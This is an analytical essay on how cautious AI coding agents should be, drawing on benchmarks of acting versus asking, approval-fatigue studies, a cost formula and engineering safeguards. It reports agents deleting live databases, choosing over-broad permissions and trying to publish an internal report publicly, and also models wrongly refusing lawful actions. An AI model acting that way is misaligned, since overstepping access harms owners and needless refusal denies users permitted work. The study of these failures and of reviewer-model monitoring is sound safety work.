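If training changes behaviour only in situations like those the model has practised, this is a bigger problem for traits than for rules. A developer can teach a rule about user edits with examples of user edits, but a trait such as humility is meant to guide the agent in situations nobody foresaw.

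A developer could test the idea by training two copies of a coding model on the same conflicting edits and teaching only one why the edits matter. Both copies could then be given a set of idle storage volumes, some of which have hidden users. If learning the reasons helps with this new task, the copy that learned them should find or ask about more of the hidden users than the other copy does, and should still delete the volumes that nobody needs.

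## When is caution too costly, and should it lie in the model at all?

An agent clearing idle storage volumes can delete one that someone needs, or interrupt people to ask about volumes that nobody needs. One objection to operational humility is that a humble agent makes the second mistake too often, which slows the work and tires the people it asks. Another is that the company's systems are at fault if an agent deletes live data, because an agent without the credentials for that data cannot delete it.

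### Acting too soon and asking too often

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8 per cent of the cases where at least two of three human judges would not have, and held back in 19.4 per cent of the cases where the majority would have acted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was more cautious, with rates of 20.2 and 29.0 per cent. The judges are only a rough standard, since each agreed with the other two in less than 80 per cent of scenarios.

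*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests models on 106 workplace scenarios in which the available evidence settles whether an action should go ahead. In one, an agent is about to send a single debt notice, and three signed checks confirm that it is lawful. The notice resembles those in Robodebt, an unlawful Australian debt-collection scheme, and 24 of the 30 model set-ups wrongly held it back.

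*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that involve using tools. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so the agent should do one but should not do the other without asking.

| Test | What the model did | Wrong when it should have held back or asked | Wrong when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | Judged a proposed action | 20–59%, depending on the model | 19–29%, depending on the model |
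| Serdar and Mertayak | Judged a proposed action | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Worked with tools | 40.9% | 19.4% |

The last row also includes some other failures, such as stopping without telling the user why. The 1.0 per cent may make the models look better than they are, because many of the unsafe scenarios come from well-known incidents that their training data probably covered.

Part of the disagreement may come from the models' different jobs. A reviewer only has to allow or stop one action, whereas an agent has a task to finish. Pochampally ran 48 scenarios with models in each role. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements as a reviewer, but ended only 4.2 per cent of its runs as an agent with a question. Every model asked less as an agent. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but the same model can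 evidently be too cautious as a reviewer and too bold as an agent.

Better questions can reduce both errors. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 coding and database tasks, and let agents question a simulated colleague. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each resolved about 60 per cent of the gaps, but 54 per cent of Opus's questions were relevant, compared with 36 per cent of Gemini's. GPT-5.3-Codex rarely asked questions and resolved 14 per cent of the gaps.

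The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps resolved and the share of questions that were relevant. An agent that resolves four gaps out of five by asking fifty questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5 per cent. When Trinh and colleagues used a version of this score as a reward, a 32-billion-parameter model resolved more of the gaps, asked a higher share of relevant questions and completed more tasks. Prompting may not be enough, since Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

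### When people stop reading the questions

Even a good question is useless if nobody reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably routine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

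An experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces most of these prompts.

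Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, one of them dangerous, and the person in charge catches a dangerous action 17 per cent of the time in the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent afterwards. If the agent asks about every action, the person has an 11 per cent chance of catching the dangerous one. If it asks about only ten, the chance is 17 per cent if the dangerous action is among them. Asking about ten prevents more harm as long as the agent picks out the dangerous action at least two times in three, and it interrupts the person a tenth as often.

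The content of the question probably matters too. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. Plans give people more to disagree with than a bare command does, but also more to think about. A request such as "May I delete this volume? I found no owner and could not search the finance project's jobs" at least shows the reader what might be wrong.

A second model can take over much of the reviewing. Anthropic's auto mode, which does this, blocked 89 per cent of the commands used in the experiment. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. However, people who choose manual approval may do different work.

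The experiment used commands that looked dangerous. Deleting an idle volume looks harmless, so a reviewing model needs information as well as good judgement. Anthropic already gives its reviewer the state of a code repository before any command that could discard unsaved work. For the volume, the reviewer would need information about the accounts department's quarterly job, which the agent also lacks.

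### How often an agent should ask

Let p be the chance that an action does harm, L the resulting loss, r the chance that the person asked will catch the problem, and k the cost of asking. Compared with acting at once, asking improves the expected result by

p × r × L − k

so it is worthwhile when p is greater than k/(rL). The table uses the earlier figures for the storage volume, a loss of 500 without a backup and 5 with one, and takes k as 0.1.

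| Chance that the person catches the problem | Ask if the risk exceeds (no backup) | Ask if the risk exceeds (working backup) |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.12% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 40% |

A backup reduces the need for questions a hundredfold, and a question is less useful if the person reading it is inattentive. The formula compares asking only with acting at once, so it leaves out other options, such as checking further or blocking access before deleting. The agent should take one of those options if the chance of harm is 5 per cent and there is no backup, because approval from somebody who catches one problem in six does not make the deletion safe.

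People already vary their caution in this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding because he does not want to "click approve all the time". When the work involves other teams, he goes back to reviewing it himself.

Models adjust their caution less reliably. In Pochampally's scenarios, models were 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to act when the action was irreversible, although some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect on how often models acted.

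Models that carry out tasks seem even less sensitive to the stakes. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine systems work, such as deleting old branches, and varied how vague the instructions were. The agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0 per cent when it described a shared or live one. Liu and colleagues likewise found that agents held back no more reliably on tasks that change records than on tasks that only require a report.

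The agents in Ji and colleagues' study did ask more when the target was unclear. According to the researchers, an agent that can see three possible branches has an obvious question to ask, but an agent warned that the system is important does not. The same difficulty arises when an idle volume has a user the agent cannot see.

A person can prevent some of an agent's questions by naming the exact resource. When the instruction named it, 68 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted had the right result and no unwanted effects, compared with 9 per cent when the instruction was vaguest about the target. The study used small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer agents may do better.

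### The engineers' case

Permissions and backups work however badly an agent reasons, and they also protect a company from faulty scripts and tired employees. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne says in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that giving an agent access to more data, tools and outside systems can greatly increase the damage from a mistake.

The first protection is a narrow permission. After the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab described Railway's access tokens, which can cover anything from a whole account to one environment of one project. A good permission should also limit the kind of operation. The PocketOS token was meant for managing web domains, but even if it had been restricted to the production environment, it might still have been able to delete production's storage.

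A separate test environment keeps experiments away from live data. Railway lets administrators restrict an environment so that other team members cannot see its settings or logs. A sandbox offers similar protection on a personal computer. According to OpenAI, most of the $HOME deletions happened without one.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Abdelwahab describes the general approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs as well as by people, and also delays the deletion of backups.

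Backups protect data only if they survive when the original is deleted and somebody can restore them. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The programme director blamed a failed backup system, and the editors had to recut the season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than to AI.

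Written rules help as well. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit policy on when to act and when to ask, they applied it correctly in at least 97 per cent of cases. The tests were short, and Mythos 5 often ignored a rule about scope after a few more steps. Still, the results suggest that if a company can easily state a rule, it should do so rather than rely on the model's judgement.

### Where permissions and backups fall short

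The people who set permissions also see only part of the system. According to Crane, PocketOS did not know what its token could delete. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, an engineer's commentary on the incident, criticises Railway for making such powerful tokens and PocketOS for keeping one in its code. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither company spotted the danger in time.

People also tend to widen permissions because narrow ones are inconvenient. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

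Agents now also set permissions. When Anthropic's staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

Many harmful actions are also within an agent's permissions. Claude Opus 5, for example, had its developer's permission to work on the database it wiped. An agent whose job is to free storage must be able to delete volumes, including some that turn out to matter. In the equipment example, the agent was allowed to assign the fourth asset, but doing so triggered a workflow that caused the harm. The company could require approval for every such action, but that would bring back approval fatigue.

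Backups cannot undo every kind of harm. In another case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it, but if the report had become public, a backup could not have made it private again.

For these reasons, Ji and colleagues recommend protections in the model, the harness and the underlying system, and say that none is sufficient alone. The harness can even affect how often a model asks the user questions. One OpenAI model did so in 31.8 per cent of runs with OpenAI's own coding tool and 10.5 per cent with another, perhaps because OpenAI's tool has a dedicated way to question the user.

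Suppose an agent wrongly deletes one in every 1,000 volumes it handles, and one backup in 50 fails. If the failures are independent, the company permanently loses data from one volume in 50,000. But the same missing information can cause both failures. If nobody has recorded that the accounts department uses a volume, the agent may delete it and the backup system may not cover it. Without a backup, every such deletion is permanent. A careful agent is most valuable in these cases, because it might find the user everyone else has missed.

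The table shows how each remedy deals with the three kinds of unknown in the example of the idle volume.

| Remedy | Fact: is anybody using the volume? | Rule: what else does deletion do? | Authority: who may decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Do not reveal users, but can keep the agent away from volumes that people have marked as important | Limit how far a hidden effect can spread, if it depends on the agent's access | Enforce decisions that somebody has already made |
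| Separate test environment | Does not reveal users of the live volume | Lets the agent find out safely, if the copy has the same rules | Does not settle this |
| Delayed deletion | Gives users time to complain, if they notice | Allows recovery, if the delay also covers backups and other linked data | Gives the owner time to object |
| Independent backups | Make a wrong guess recoverable, apart from the interruption | Help if the deletion cannot reach them | Do not supply consent |
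| An agent that checks and asks | May find a user | May find the rule in documentation or by testing a copy | Can ask the owner, if it can find one |

No remedy covers every cell in the table. A 48-hour delay, for example, is too short to protect a job that runs quarterly. Authority is the hardest column for engineers to cover, because a permission records only what somebody thought to decide in advance.

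Good engineering also partly addresses the complaint about slowness, because an agent needs to ask less often when it knows that people can undo its mistakes. But an agent used to a 48-hour delay on deletions in one system may delete more freely in a system without one, so a company should state in each tool's description whether its actions can be undone, and for how long.
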